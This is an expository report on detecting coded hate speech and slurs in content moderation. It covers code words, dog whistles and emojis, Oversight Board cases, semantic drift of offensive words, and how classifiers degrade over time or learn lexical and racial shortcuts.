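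### Comparing a word's neighbours

The classifier relied on people who already knew the code words. In *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media*, Taylor, Peignon and Chen (2017) tried to find code words that outsiders had not noticed. They traced the Twitter accounts of writers for two white supremacist websites, then the accounts connected with those writers. They calculated separate embeddings, lists of numbers that represent how a word is used, from this kind of text and from relatively clean text. They then looked up the words in each collection whose grammatical use was most similar to that of "skypes".

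| Text | Words that behaved most like "skypes" |
|---|---|
| Relatively clean | "whatsapp", "line", "snapchat", "imessage" |
| Hateful | "cockroaches", an outdated word for Black people, "facebook", "animals" |

If people write that "skypes" must be expelled from a country, they are using the word where the name of a group of people would normally be. Someone who doesn't know which group the writer means can still see this from the word's neighbours. Embeddings based on general topic were less helpful, because even in the hateful text they placed "skypes" close to words such as "chat" and "dropbox".

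Magu and Luo (2018), in *Determining Code Words in Euphemistic Hate Speech Using Word Embedding Networks*, started from one known code word and used it to find others. They selected 850 hateful tweets containing "skypes" and worked as follows:

1. They kept the nouns and removed those that were already negative, too general ("people") or too specific (a politician's name). They also removed words directly connected with Jews.
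2. They took an embedding for each remaining word from a model trained on news articles, and measured how far apart the words were in ordinary use.
3. They built a network, linking two words if they had appeared together in a tweet.
4. They ranked the words by eigenvector centrality, which gives a word a high score if it has links to other high-scoring words:

score of a word = c × Σ (weight of each link × score of the linked word)

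Here c is a constant. The method suits code words because people often used several in one tweet, while news articles would seldom mention search engines together with sweets or car salesmen. The table compares the resulting ranks with a simple ranking by frequency.

| Code word | Rank by frequency | Rank in the network |
|---|---|---|
| google | 10 | 1 |
| skittle | 23 | 2 |
| yahoo | 67 | 3 |
| car salesman | 232 | 4 |
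| bing | 195 | 22 |
| pepe | 137 | 30 |
| butterfly | 459 | 215 |

Three more code words had no embedding in the news model, so the method couldn't find them. The researchers removed some unsuitable words by hand and already knew which words the method was supposed to find, so a moderator facing an unfamiliar code would have a harder task. This method and the one from Taylor and colleagues both produce a list of suspicious words, and someone still has to decide which posts use them as insults.

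### Predicting a hidden word

Another approach starts from the topic people are trying to disguise. In *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021) looked for slang names for drugs, weapons and sex. They took sentences containing a plain word such as "heroin", hid the word, and had BERT predict it. The gap in "former ___ addict" clearly needs a drug, but "Why is it so hard to find ___?" could be about almost anything, so they kept a sentence only if BERT's top five predictions included one of the plain words.

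For every word in its vocabulary, BERT gave a probability of filling each remaining gap. The researchers added these up:

score of a candidate = Σ (its probability in each sentence)

High-scoring words were likely to be slang for the topic. A second program estimated which drug, weapon or sexual term each one stood for.

| | Drugs | Weapons | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct among the top 10 candidates | 50% | 40% | 70% |
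| Correct among the top 100 candidates | 36% | 20% | 19% |
| Meaning identified at the first attempt | 20% | 33% | 32% |
| Same, by guessing | 3% | 11% | 8% |

The first two rows slightly understate the method's accuracy, because some of the "wrong" candidates were real slang missing from the reference lists. The method was much less successful on hate speech, where it produced many false matches for racial slurs. Zhu and colleagues think this is because people use slurs loosely and interchangeably with general swearwords. Almost any insult fits in "you stupid ___", while only a few words fit before "addict".

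### What language models know about code words

Language models may be able to explain a code word because someone has explained it online. Mendelsohn and colleagues tested GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on a glossary of 340 dog whistles. It explained the covert meaning in 8.5% of its answers when the prompt included neither a definition of "dog whistle" nor a hint that the expression had a secret meaning, and in 54.3% when the prompt included both. Across all prompts, it did much better with expressions from mainstream politics (56%) than with those from the internet (29%).

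They also put slurs, ordinary group names and dog whistles into the same hateful sentences and scored them for toxicity with Perspective API. The sentences with dog whistles scored lowest. Surprisingly, slurs scored lower on average than ordinary group names, perhaps because Perspective didn't recognise some of the slurs as referring to groups.

Kruk and colleagues tested later models and 62 crowd workers on 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models had a few examples to follow.

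| | Crowd workers | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog whistle? | 67% | 87% | 87% |
| Which expression is it? | 49% | 71% | 76% |
| What does it mean? | 47% | 67% | 74% |

The models did better than the crowd workers, but that is a low standard because speakers choose dog whistles that most people will miss. The models sometimes detected hostility but attributed it to the wrong expression.

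GPT-4 did better when the researchers told it what coded meaning an expression could have and asked which of ten sentences used that meaning. When they counted only answers that stayed the same over repeated runs, up to 96% of the uses it marked as coded were correct. They then ran a version of this method on 100,000 passages from Reddit and Congress and collected 16,550 probable dog whistles. They checked 400 of these by hand and found that 85% were correct, or 89% including coded meanings missing from the glossary.

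Most of the remaining errors were passages in which the speaker referred to the coded meaning without endorsing it. In 2001 Representative Cynthia McKinney warned that the "terrorist campaign" might become a war against Islam, and GPT-4 counted this as a dog whistle. Kruk and colleagues contrast it with a 2003 speech in which Senator Robert Byrd warned of "terrorists lying in wait", which they consider an intentional dog whistle against Muslims, though Byrd could have meant only terrorists. Careful annotators can disagree about a second meaning that the speaker can plausibly deny, so accuracy figures for dog whistles depend partly on how suspicious the annotators are.

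In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a wider range of coded language. They used 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, 44.8% of which contained a disguised expression. They ran each model with a basic prompt and with one that also described the main ways people disguise meanings.

| Model | Correct, basic prompt | Correct, with descriptions |
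|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 82.8% |

A system that always answered "no" would have been right about 55% of the time. Two older methods based on embeddings scored 52% and 59%, and two classifiers trained on labelled posts scored 68%, even though the training and test posts shared no search terms. Even with the descriptions, the language models found only 59–66% of the disguised expressions, so they missed many that a moderator would need to examine.

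*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested how well models detect coded language in Chinese online reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the fewest coded reviews, while the small model Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision.

Neither study was specifically about hate speech, and a post can contain a disguised expression without being abusive. Mendelsohn and colleagues point out that people also use coded language to evade censorship by authoritarian governments, and that marginalised groups use it for safety. A good detector could expose these people too.

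### The monkey-emoji decision

Emojis can also serve as code words. The Oversight Board's decision *Emojis Targeting Black People* (10 February 2026) concerns two posts from May 2025 that Meta had left online.

The first was a Facebook video from Brazil. It showed a scene from the film *The Hangover*, dubbed into Portuguese, in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. The user had labelled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid" and added text about boys becoming prominent in Brazilian football. The caption was a monkey emoji. The video therefore compared young Brazilian players, many of whom are Black, to an animal that two clubs were fighting over. Twelve people reported it.

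The second was a comment on Instagram in Ireland. Another user had posted a video condemning teenagers who had shouted a racist slur at a Black woman in the street. The commenter wanted the situation to "blow up" and looked forward to "glorious fun with all the" monkeys in the street, using emojis instead of the word "monkeys". Sixty-two people reported the comment.

Meta's software flagged both posts as possible violations but didn't act on either. It classified the Brazilian video as acceptable, and it couldn't identify the Irish comment as English with enough confidence. Meta told the Board that its classifiers focus on explicit violations to avoid removing harmless posts. Its language models, which mainly recheck posts already marked for removal, were not used.

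Users reported both posts, but Meta didn't prioritise them for human review. When those users appealed, reviewers left the posts up. Meta attributed this to ambiguous context, incomplete reviews, mistakes in applying its guidance on emojis, and problems with language and software. One fault sent the Brazilian video to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese. Yet Meta's guidance for reviewers already listed the monkey emoji as a possible way of comparing people to animals. Meta removed both posts in July 2025, after the Board chose the cases.

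The Board found that both posts broke Meta's rule against dehumanising comparisons, which lists comparing Black people to apes. It considered removal necessary because the posts encouraged discrimination and hostility, and thought a warning label would not have been enough.

Adding the emoji to a word list would have caught both posts, along with many harmless ones. The Board examined the 150 public posts with the emoji that attracted the most engagement on Facebook and Instagram over a year. Most were videos of monkeys, memes or light-hearted pranks. In posts about Black people, some users compared them to animals, others described or condemned racism, and some who appeared to be Black used the emoji about themselves or as a joke. Many of the posts about football were dehumanising. The Board gave no percentages, and the most popular posts may not be typical, since abuse often appears in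 comments that few people see.

Emojis are common enough in racist abuse that platforms can't ignore them. Meta's Oversight Board cites a 2020 study of tweets sent to footballers, in which 29% of the racially abusive messages used emojis. Cohen Montemayor (2025) described similar abuse of Jews with the word "juice" and the juice-box emoji in *Policy Recommendations Regarding Meta Oversight Board Cases Involving Coded Language*, a comment to the Board on behalf of the campaign group CyberWell.

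A filter would need different context for each post. In the Brazilian case, it would have to combine the film scene, the text over it and the history of monkey chants at Black players. In the Irish case, the comment doesn't mention Black people, so the filter would have to consider the video it was answering. Comparing the emoji's neighbours across communities might show that some people use it to refer to a group, but wouldn't show what this commenter meant.

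The Board recommended that Meta audit the examples it uses to train its classifiers, coordinate its work against hateful campaigns, and monitor emoji abuse around major sporting events. Meta's reply, *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025, updated April 2026), describes the coordination as work the company already does and says it is "implementing in full" the other two recommendations. This overstates its response on the audit. The Board had asked for detailed results and a list of improvements, but Meta said that it generally updates the training data every day and would consider how to share "relevant insights" confidentially.

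## How offensive words change meaning over time

Most offensive words change meaning slowly, as speakers copy one another without a plan, a process linguists call semantic drift. The change can also be fast and deliberate, as when 4chan users turned "Skype" into a code word in a day. Filters that aren't updated will miss words that have become insults and remove words that are no longer insulting.

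Words can drift in several ways:

- **Worsening**, or pejoration: a word gains a negative meaning or association. "Propaganda" once meant simply the spreading of a doctrine.
- **Improvement**, or amelioration: a word gains a positive one. "Terrific" used to mean terrifying. Reclamation is a form of improvement that speakers often bring about on purpose.
- **Weakening**: a word loses force. "Damn" was a serious curse when most people who heard it feared hell.
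- **Broadening**: a word applies to more people or things. "Idiot" was once a medical category and now insults anyone who does something silly.

A word can change in several ways at once. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, give the example of "gammon", a British word for ham that became a political insult. It gained a new meaning, moved into discussions of politics and became more negative.

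Words that become offensive often keep their old meaning. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) collects 19 English words that have gained a derogatory meaning and kept an ordinary one. They include words for objects, plants or animals ("snowflake", "pansy"), names and occupations ("Karen", "wench"), and descriptions ("inbred"). A word list that included "snowflake" would also flag harmless uses, such as those in weather reports.

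The researchers started with 21,263 entries from nine lists of offensive words. After several rounds of filtering, they asked two of Google's Gemini models to judge the remaining words, once as an early 20th-century linguist and once as a modern one, and looked for words whose verdicts differed between the two roles. They ended up with 19, probably a small fraction of such words, because two runs of the same model agreed on only about 20% of their answers. All 19 had worsened in meaning, but this result is partly due to the choice of texts. The researchers compared American newspapers from 1770 to 1964, which seldom printed insults, with modern posts that came mostly from extremist forums. For example, their list includes "swine", which English speakers were already using as an insult centuries ago.

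### The euphemism treadmill

The psychologist Steven Pinker described one common route to worsening in a 1994 *New York Times* article. People replace an offensive word with a polite one. The polite word refers to the same thing, so it acquires the same associations, and eventually people need another replacement. Pinker called this the euphemism treadmill. The linguist Sharon Henderson Taylor had described the same cycle in 1974, in an article on words for low intelligence, and the medical terms for intellectual disability are still the standard example:

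1. Doctors in the early 20th century used "idiot", "imbecile" and "moron" as technical terms for different degrees of disability. All three became everyday insults.
2. "Mental retardation" replaced them as the clinical term, and people shortened it to the r-word.
3. The US Congress replaced that term with "intellectual disability" in federal law in 2010, and the American Psychiatric Association did the same in its diagnostic manual in 2013.
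4. "Special", from "special education" and "special needs", has also become a playground insult.

NOTUS's *Why the R-Word Is the Defining Slur of the Trump Era*, an essay by the neurodiversity advocate Sadie Dingfelder, suggests why the R-word, once a clinical term, became an insult when it did. A 1975 law gave disabled American children the right to a public education, but schools mostly taught them in separate classrooms and transported them on separate buses. Other children could see them every day without getting to know them, and could use the official term as an insult. The word later became an insult for anything stupid or uncool. A campaign that began in 2009 made it much less acceptable, but Dingfelder argues that people's contempt for those it had described remained.

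This fits Pinker's explanation that attitudes towards a group affect its name more than the name affects the attitudes. If he is right, a name should stop becoming offensive once people respect the group.

However, many euphemisms haven't become offensive. "Passed away" has been polite for centuries, though people fear death as much as ever. "Toilet" and "lavatory" were once delicate words for a place to wash or dress, and they have lost that delicacy without becoming serious insults. Euphemisms seem to become most offensive when speakers can use them to put particular people down, and "passed away" is little use for that because everyone dies.

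"Black" does not fit Pinker's treadmill well. It replaced "Negro" as the usual American term in the 1960s and 1970s and is still acceptable, even though racism persists. Many Black people had chosen the word themselves, which may have kept it from becoming offensive. "Intellectual disability" has so far produced no insult as common as the r-word, but the term is recent and awkward to shout. The treadmill is therefore better understood as a tendency than as a law, and an operator has no good reason to add a new polite term to a word list just because it is expected to become offensive.

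### The return of the r-word

The treadmill also doesn't explain why people take up an old slur again. On 27 November 2025, President Trump used the r-word about Minnesota governor Tim Walz on Truth Social. Benton and Peterka-Benton (2025) found in *“R-word” slurs triple on X after Donald Trump’s Thanksgiving post* that posts on X containing the word rose by 225.7% from the day before his post to the day after. They counted 1,129,438 such posts in the week to 4 December.

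The number had also tripled in January 2025, after X's owner, Elon Musk, used the word. Montclair State University, where both researchers work, reported 312,642 posts for that earlier study. Benton and Peterka-Benton say that use never fell back to its previous level. The Western Front's *Using the R-word is so 2008*, an opinion piece in a student newspaper, credits the university with finding a rise from 2,000 posts a day in 2020 to 46,000 in 2026, but doesn't explain the counting method.

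These counts include posts criticising Trump or Musk for saying the word. The most shared, liked and viewed posts mostly supported its use, but they don't show what proportion of all the posts did. The word had also never gone out of use. Benton and Peterka-Benton cite a 2018 analysis in which the research company Kantar found slurs in six out of ten posts it examined about people with intellectual disabilities.

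The figures are good evidence that many users now feel freer to say the r-word, but they don't show that it has become milder. In the NOTUS essay, Madeline Stuart, a model with Down syndrome, says that people who joke with the word "are making us feel like we are the joke". A classifier trained on posts from 2026 could learn that the word is common in popular posts, and could stop flagging it if its annotators had also got used to it.

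### "Tugeges" in Kenya

A word's meaning can also worsen and broaden within a few years, as Meta found with the Kenyan word "tugeges". It comes from "gega", a Kikuyu verb meaning to stare in puzzlement. A "kagege" is someone so confused that they gape at the world, and "tugeges" is the plural.

During Kenya's 2022 general election, "tugeges" was widely used for Kikuyu voters who, according to the people using the word, hadn't thought about the consequences of their vote. The Kikuyu are the country's largest ethnic group. Election campaigns there often appeal to ethnic loyalty, and about 1,200 people died in violence after the disputed December 2007 election. The Oversight Board accepts that in 2022 the word could have met Meta's definition of a slur.

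The use of *tugege* then broadened. In September 2023, Kenyans.co.ke's *NCIC Dismisses Reports of Banning 'Tugege' Phrase* reported that leaders from the Mount Kenya region were using it for politicians who blindly followed the government. A rumour had spread that the National Cohesion and Integration Commission (NCIC), a state body that works to reduce ethnic conflict, would ban the word and that people who used it could be arrested. The commission told Kenyans to ignore the rumour, according to The Star's *NCIC refutes claims it has banned use of word tugege* (2023).

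Meta added "tugeges" to its slur list for Swahili markets in January 2024, defining it as an r-word insult for Kikuyu people. The commission's chairman, Samuel Kobia, said on 18 June 2024 that calling people "tugeges" for supporting a political side was wrong. In a statement reported by Nairobi Leo, he called the word "hurtful" and said that it "demeans, and dehumanizes people". The commission had left the word out of the list of hate-speech terms it published in April 2022 (public comment to the Oversight Board, 2025) and has not added it since.

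The disputed comment appeared in February 2025. Rigathi Gachagua, a Kikuyu politician whom parliament had removed as deputy president a few months earlier, had backed Raila Odinga, a Luo, to lead the African Union. One Facebook user wrote that Gachagua only wanted to become more popular among the Luo. Another replied that such explanations were for "tugeges", meaning Gachagua's supporters. Meta's software removed the reply and gave its writer a strike, which can lead to account restrictions. A moderator rejected the writer's appeal.

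The writer then appealed to the Oversight Board, which asked Meta in June why the word was on the list. Meta reviewed the word again and found that people now also used it to criticise politicians for their political roles. Meta took the word off the list that summer (the Board's decision gives both June and July) and restored the comment on 23 July, five months after removing it. The appeal exposed the mistake, since Meta's routine audit of its lists began only afterwards.

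On 9 December 2025, the Oversight Board ruled that "tugeges" should not have counted as a slur when the user posted the comment. The Board added that the word arguably should not have counted as one even in January 2024. It found that many Kenyans were using the word to criticise blind political loyalty in people of any ethnic group, and that other languages in the country have similar words.

The Kenyans.co.ke report supports the Board on timing, because it shows that the broader use existed months before Meta listed the word. Kobia's statement challenges the ruling less than it seems to, since Kobia objected to demeaning people for their politics and didn't mention ethnicity. "Tugeges" can be a cruel word without being a slur under Meta's rules, which protect ethnic groups but not political ones. It might still be a slur under Stojnić and Lepore's wider definition, which includes contempt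 for people's ideology. The comment is also ambiguous. Many of Gachagua's supporters are Kikuyu, so a reader could take the word in its older, ethnic sense.

The Oversight Board recommended giving users a chance to correct a post that may break the rule on hateful conduct. Meta replied that it already had comparable tools, including a short course that erases a first strike. But a user can take that course only after Meta has removed something. Meta's automatic removal of listed slurs in Kenya is due to continue until the 2027 election. In the Board's *The Most Important Thing* (2026), Rachel Olpengs, who coordinates a Kenyan coalition on freedom of expression, warned that other words would change meaning during the campaign.

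### When does a new insult become a slur?

"Clanker" comes from *Star Wars*, where characters use it for robots. In 2025 people began using it for chatbots and other AI systems, and argued about whether it was a slur. Mütt (2026) studied the argument in news articles and on Reddit for a master's thesis, *Enregisterment and AI-Conditioned Pejoratives*.

Mütt argues that "clanker" isn't a slur in the usual philosophical sense, because it usually targets machines, not a group of people. Many speakers agreed, but others treated it like a slur. Some pointed out that people who used it also used other slurs. Related invented words such as "tinskin" resemble insults about skin colour, and some speakers found them close to racism.

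A stronger reason to think "clanker" isn't a slur is that its contempt isn't directed at people, rather than that a chatbot has no feelings to hurt, since speakers can derogate people who never hear the slur. Some new words in this vocabulary do target people. "Prompstitute", for example, insults people who use generative AI, but it criticises them for something they do, which makes it more like a general insult.

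"Clanker" would come much closer to being a slur if speakers used it for a group of people, such as those with artificial limbs, and hearers recognised the contempt without an explanation. Philosophers who reserve the term "slur" for words aimed at oppressed groups would also require that the group be oppressed. Under Anderson and Lepore's theory, a ban is what makes a word a slur, so "clanker" could become one if enough people prohibited it, even if it still referred only to machines.

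The noun "slur" may be changing meaning too. Mütt cites Nunberg's view that the modern category took shape only in the late 20th century, during struggles over racism. One complaint in the discussions was that people now seem to need slurs for everything. If speakers apply the noun to insults for software, its meaning will broaden and perhaps weaken.

Moderators can wait for the argument over "clanker" to settle. Meta's rules protect people, so insulting a chatbot doesn't break the rules. A post that uses robots to stand in for a racial group might break them, but it could do that without the word "clanker", so adding the word to a list would be a poor way to find such posts.

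### Measuring drift

Linguists can measure drift by comparing a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents how people use it, between two periods. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows or "vectors" a and b:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

drift = 1 − cosine similarity

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers in a and b and adding the results, and |a| is the length of the arrow a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, which count how often a word appears near weather words and near political words.

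| | Near weather words | Near political words |
|---|---|---|
| "snowflake" in 1990 | 10 | 0 |
| "snowflake" in 2020 | 6 | 8 |
| "icicle" in 1990 | 10 | 0 |
| "icicle" in 2020 | 5 | 0 |

For "snowflake", a · b is 10 × 6 + 0 × 8 = 60, and both arrows have length 10. The similarity is 60 / 100 = 0.6, so the drift is 0.4. For "icicle", the similarity is 50 / (10 × 5) = 1, so the drift is zero. People used "icicle" half as often in 2020, but in the same kind of context.

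Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. If a program calculates them separately for each period, the numbers can't be compared directly, so researchers first rotate one set to fit the other. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky applied such methods to two centuries of texts in four languages in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (2016). They proposed that common words change meaning more slowly than rare ones, and that words with many meanings change faster than equally common words with few. If so, rare slang with several meanings would need checking most often.

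A drift of 0.4 doesn't show whether a word's meaning became better or worse. Researchers can check this by seeing whether the word has moved closer to positive or negative words. *A State-of-the-Art of Semantic Change Computation* (2018) describes a study that applied this idea to Google's collection of digitised books and found that "aggressive" had improved, while "fatal" and "propaganda" had worsened. Few known cases are available for testing such methods. *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* (2026) lists only six words known to have improved, including "terrific" and "brilliant".

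One embedding per period also mixes a word's meanings together. The numbers for "snowflake" in 2020 are an average of weather reports and political insults. Newer models calculate a separate vector for each appearance of a word, so researchers can compare every early appearance with every late one:

average distance = (1 / (n × m)) × Σ (1 − cosine similarity of each pair)

where n and m are the numbers of early and late appearances. They can also group similar appearances and look for a group that didn't exist before, which is more useful for moderation because it separates the insult from the weather.

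Neither measure is reliable if the two collections come from different kinds of source. In the invented example, "snowflake" would seem to drift just as much if the 1990 texts were weather reports and the 2020 texts came from a political forum, even if nobody had changed how they used the word. The contrast between newspapers and extremist forums in Franzese and colleagues' data creates the same problem.

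### Testing classifiers on later text

A classifier learns how people wrote when its developers collected the training examples. *Building for Tomorrow* (2022) found that text classifiers in general, including those built on newer language models, become less accurate as their training data ages.

*Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) measured how change over time affects abuse detection. The study divided five collections of posts into training and test sets in two ways. The random split mixed old and new posts in both sets. The chronological split used the oldest 70% of posts for training and the newest 15% for testing. The table shows macro-F1 scores out of 100.

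| Posts | Period covered | Random split | Chronological split | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, sexism and racism | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 | 16.9 |
| Italian, hate speech | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 | 9.7 |
| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 | 0.8 |
| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 | 0.7 |
| English, general abuse | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 | 0.5 |

In the first collection, the classifier mainly became worse at finding abuse. A version already trained on other hate-speech data found 84% of the abusive tweets with a random split but only 40% with a chronological split, while its precision rose slightly.

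Most of this loss had little to do with words changing meaning. Many of the later abusive tweets were about contestants on an Australian cooking show, *My Kitchen Rules*, whose names hardly appeared in the earlier tweets used to train the classifier. The annotators knew the show and labelled tweets such as "Kat on #mkr is such a horrible person" as sexist. Some of those labels are debatable, since a viewer can dislike one contestant without being sexist. The Chinese researchers had collected posts using general terms such as "feminism" instead of the names of current events, which may explain why eight years made so little difference.

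A random split can also make a classifier look better than it is, because tweets about the same show end up in both the training and test sets. Jin and colleagues removed words related to particular topics from the English tweets, which narrowed the gap between the random-split score and the score on later tweets from 12.9 points to 9.7. But the score on later tweets fell from 74.7 to 72.1, and the gap narrowed only because the random-split score fell further. They also describe an earlier Italian study by Florio and colleagues, in which adding recent training examples helped a lot but simply adding more examples did not.

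Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, without training any of them on the test data. GPT-4o scored best overall, but its F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 on the 2017 data to 0.60 on the 2022 data. The researchers suggest that models rely too heavily on older meanings, such as "gammon" meaning ham. This probably doesn't explain most of the fall, because GPT-4o's training data extended to October 2023.

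A simpler explanation is that the later test posts included less hate. One of the weaker models, FLAN-T5-small, had an F1 of zero for hateful posts every year, apparently because it called everything harmless. If p is the share of posts that really are harmless, such a model's F1 for harmless posts is:

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

That score rose from 0.67 to 0.83, which implies that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to 29%. Precision falls as hateful posts become rarer, and F1 falls with it. If GPT-4o had kept producing false positives and false negatives at its 2017 rates, its F1 would still have dropped to about 0.64. Only the remaining drop of about 0.03 needs another explanation, such as changes in language.

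The researchers also took 341 sentences and replaced a word in each with a recent one, such as "doomscrolling", without changing the meaning. GPT-4o's classification changed for 9.4% of them and Perspective API's for 2.9%. These changes are clearly mistakes, but most of the new words weren't insults, so the test is better evidence that unfamiliar vocabulary can affect a model's classifications than of how well models recognise new slurs.

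### Words, topics, readers and rules

A filter's accuracy can fall for several reasons that have nothing to do with a word's meaning, and each calls for a different repair.

| What changed | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| A word's meaning | "tugeges" broadens from Kikuyu voters to anyone who follows a politician blindly | revise the list entry or definition |
| The topic | users start arguing about a new cooking show | add recent training examples |
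| Readers' norms | annotators become stricter or more tolerant about casual use of the r-word | label old examples again |
| The platform's rules | Meta allows some insults to migrants from January 2025 | rewrite the policy prompt or retrain the classifier |

The causes can also overlap. The r-word spread on X after Musk bought the company and relaxed its moderation, so people's habits and the platform's rules changed together. Di Bonaventura and colleagues consider the different kinds of change hard to separate and don't try to do so.

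Labels for a word can change because readers' norms, the labeling rules or the word's meaning changed. An operator can separate some of these causes by holding one thing fixed. If new annotators label posts from 2016 under the 2016 rules and disagree with the original labels more often than annotators normally disagree with one another, readers' norms have probably changed. If the same annotators apply both the old and the new rules to those posts, any difference comes from the rules. The operator can test for a change in a word's meaning by comparing old and new posts on the same topic from the same forum. Without such checks, an operator might retrain a classifier on thousands of new posts when deleting one word from a list would have been enough.

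## Why trained classifiers still react to single words

A trained classifier can treat a slur much as a word list does. It learns to do this from training posts, which researchers have often found by searching for offensive words.

### From search term to shortcut

Abuse is too rare for researchers to collect it by picking posts at random. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. At 0.1%, annotators would have to read a million tweets to find a thousand abusive ones, so researchers usually search for suspect words or topics and label the results.

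Davidson and colleagues built their 2017 collection from a word list on Hatebase, a website where internet users submit terms they consider hateful. They found 33,458 Twitter users who had used a listed term, then drew about 25,000 tweets containing such terms from those users' posts. Paid workers labelled only 5% of the tweets as hate speech and 76% as offensive. Some harmless tweets entered the collection only because the list contained "bird" and "charlie". *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) reports that the list also contains "India".

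Every tweet in such a collection contains a listed word, so a classifier trained on it gets no examples of hatred expressed in other words. The workers also generally labelled tweets with the harsher spelling of the n-word as hate speech, and those with sexist insults as merely offensive. A model can therefore get many labels right by learning lexical shortcuts, which are rules that link a single word to its usual label and work well enough in training to replace a fuller understanding.

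A small calculation shows how strong a shortcut can be. Suppose half of all training posts are hateful, but 90% of those containing a certain slur are. Classifiers commonly add up evidence as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that a post is hateful:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2

Log-odds of zero mean an even chance. The slur alone puts a post at 2.2, so the rest of the post must contribute less than −2.2 for the classifier to score the whole post as more likely harmless than not. In the table, the rest of the post is a phrase such as "is a slur, so stop saying it", and each row assumes a different strength of evidence from that phrase.

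| How much more common the phrase is in harmless posts | Its log-odds | Total | Probability that the post is hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common | 0 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 2 times | −0.7 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 5 times | −1.6 | 0.6 | 64% |
| 20 times | −3.0 | −0.8 | 31% |

A classifier that scores each word or phrase separately treats a slur and the phrase around it as independent clues. A neural classifier can learn that a slur inside quotation marks differs from one outside them, but only if its training posts include enough quotations. If 90% of the posts with a slur are hateful, very few may be quotations. In Kurrek and colleagues' Reddit corpus, only about half of the uses were derogatory, so the slur alone would have log-odds of derogatory use close to zero.

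### Football, "gay" and African American English

A classifier can also learn to treat a harmless word as a sign of abuse. In 2016 Waseem and Hovy collected about 16,000 tweets by searching for expressions likely to appear near abuse. Many of the tweets were about whether women should be football commentators, and many of those were sexist. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the collection, then ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them as abusive, though at most 5% were.

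On the original collection, this type of classifier had an F1 of 80.5. The score fell to 74.7 when the researchers removed 25 topic words, such as "announcer". When they tested the classifier on five other collections, F1 was between 53 and 62. Topic words don't explain all of that loss. One account wrote 99% of the tweets labelled racist, so the classifier could also have learned one person's style.

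Names of groups can become shortcuts too, because people who hate a group mention it often. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), by Dixon, Li and colleagues of Google's Jigsaw unit, describes a toxicity classifier for Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. In the training data, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About a tenth of the comments were toxic, so the word appeared in roughly 0.23% of the harmless ones. That made it about 13 times as common in toxic comments, and ln 13 is about 2.6. On these figures, an ordinary word for a group was stronger evidence of toxicity than the slur in the invented example.

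Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly to the classifier's training data. They then tested the classifier on invented sentences such as "I am ___" and "I hate all ___", filled in with the names of different groups. The chance that the classifier ranked a random toxic sentence above a random harmless one rose from 95.2% to 96.0%, and it did almost as well as before on ordinary comments. The gain was small, but adding the same number of random passages didn't help. The method works only for words that developers already know to be a problem.

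Annotators' own reactions can also create shortcuts. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied this in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, using a program that estimates from a tweet's words whether it is in African American English. They trained a classifier on Davidson and colleagues' tweets. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the classifier flagged 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Perspective API showed the same tendency. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, but gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in African American English, a score of 95%.

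The researchers also asked paid workers to rate 1,351 tweets. Without any information about dialect, the workers rated African American English tweets as something that could offend someone 42.5% of the time. That share fell to 33.1% when the researchers told them the likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they also encouraged them to consider the writer's likely race. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have given milder ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. But the experiment suggests part of the bias came from annotators who misjudged the dialect.

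In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found similar racial bias in classifiers trained on each of the five Twitter datasets they examined, so the bias was not limited to one research team's data.

### Making the model rely less on group names

Developers can simply delete the troublesome words, but then the classifier can't tell which group a post attacks. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) tried a subtler correction in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*. They trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with many far-right users. To estimate a word's importance, a program blanked it out, varied the words around it and measured the average change in the hate score. The researchers then penalised the model during training for relying on any of 25 group names, such as "Muslim" and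 "black":

training loss = classification error + α × Σ (importance of each group name)²

A larger α means a stronger penalty. The test for false positives used 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained these names and were assumed not to be hate speech. The original model had flagged a sentence in which the African context showed that "black against black" described ethnic hatred.

| Version of the model | F1 on Gab posts | News articles correctly passed |
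|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.9 | 77.8% |
| Group names deleted | 63.4 | 89.8% |
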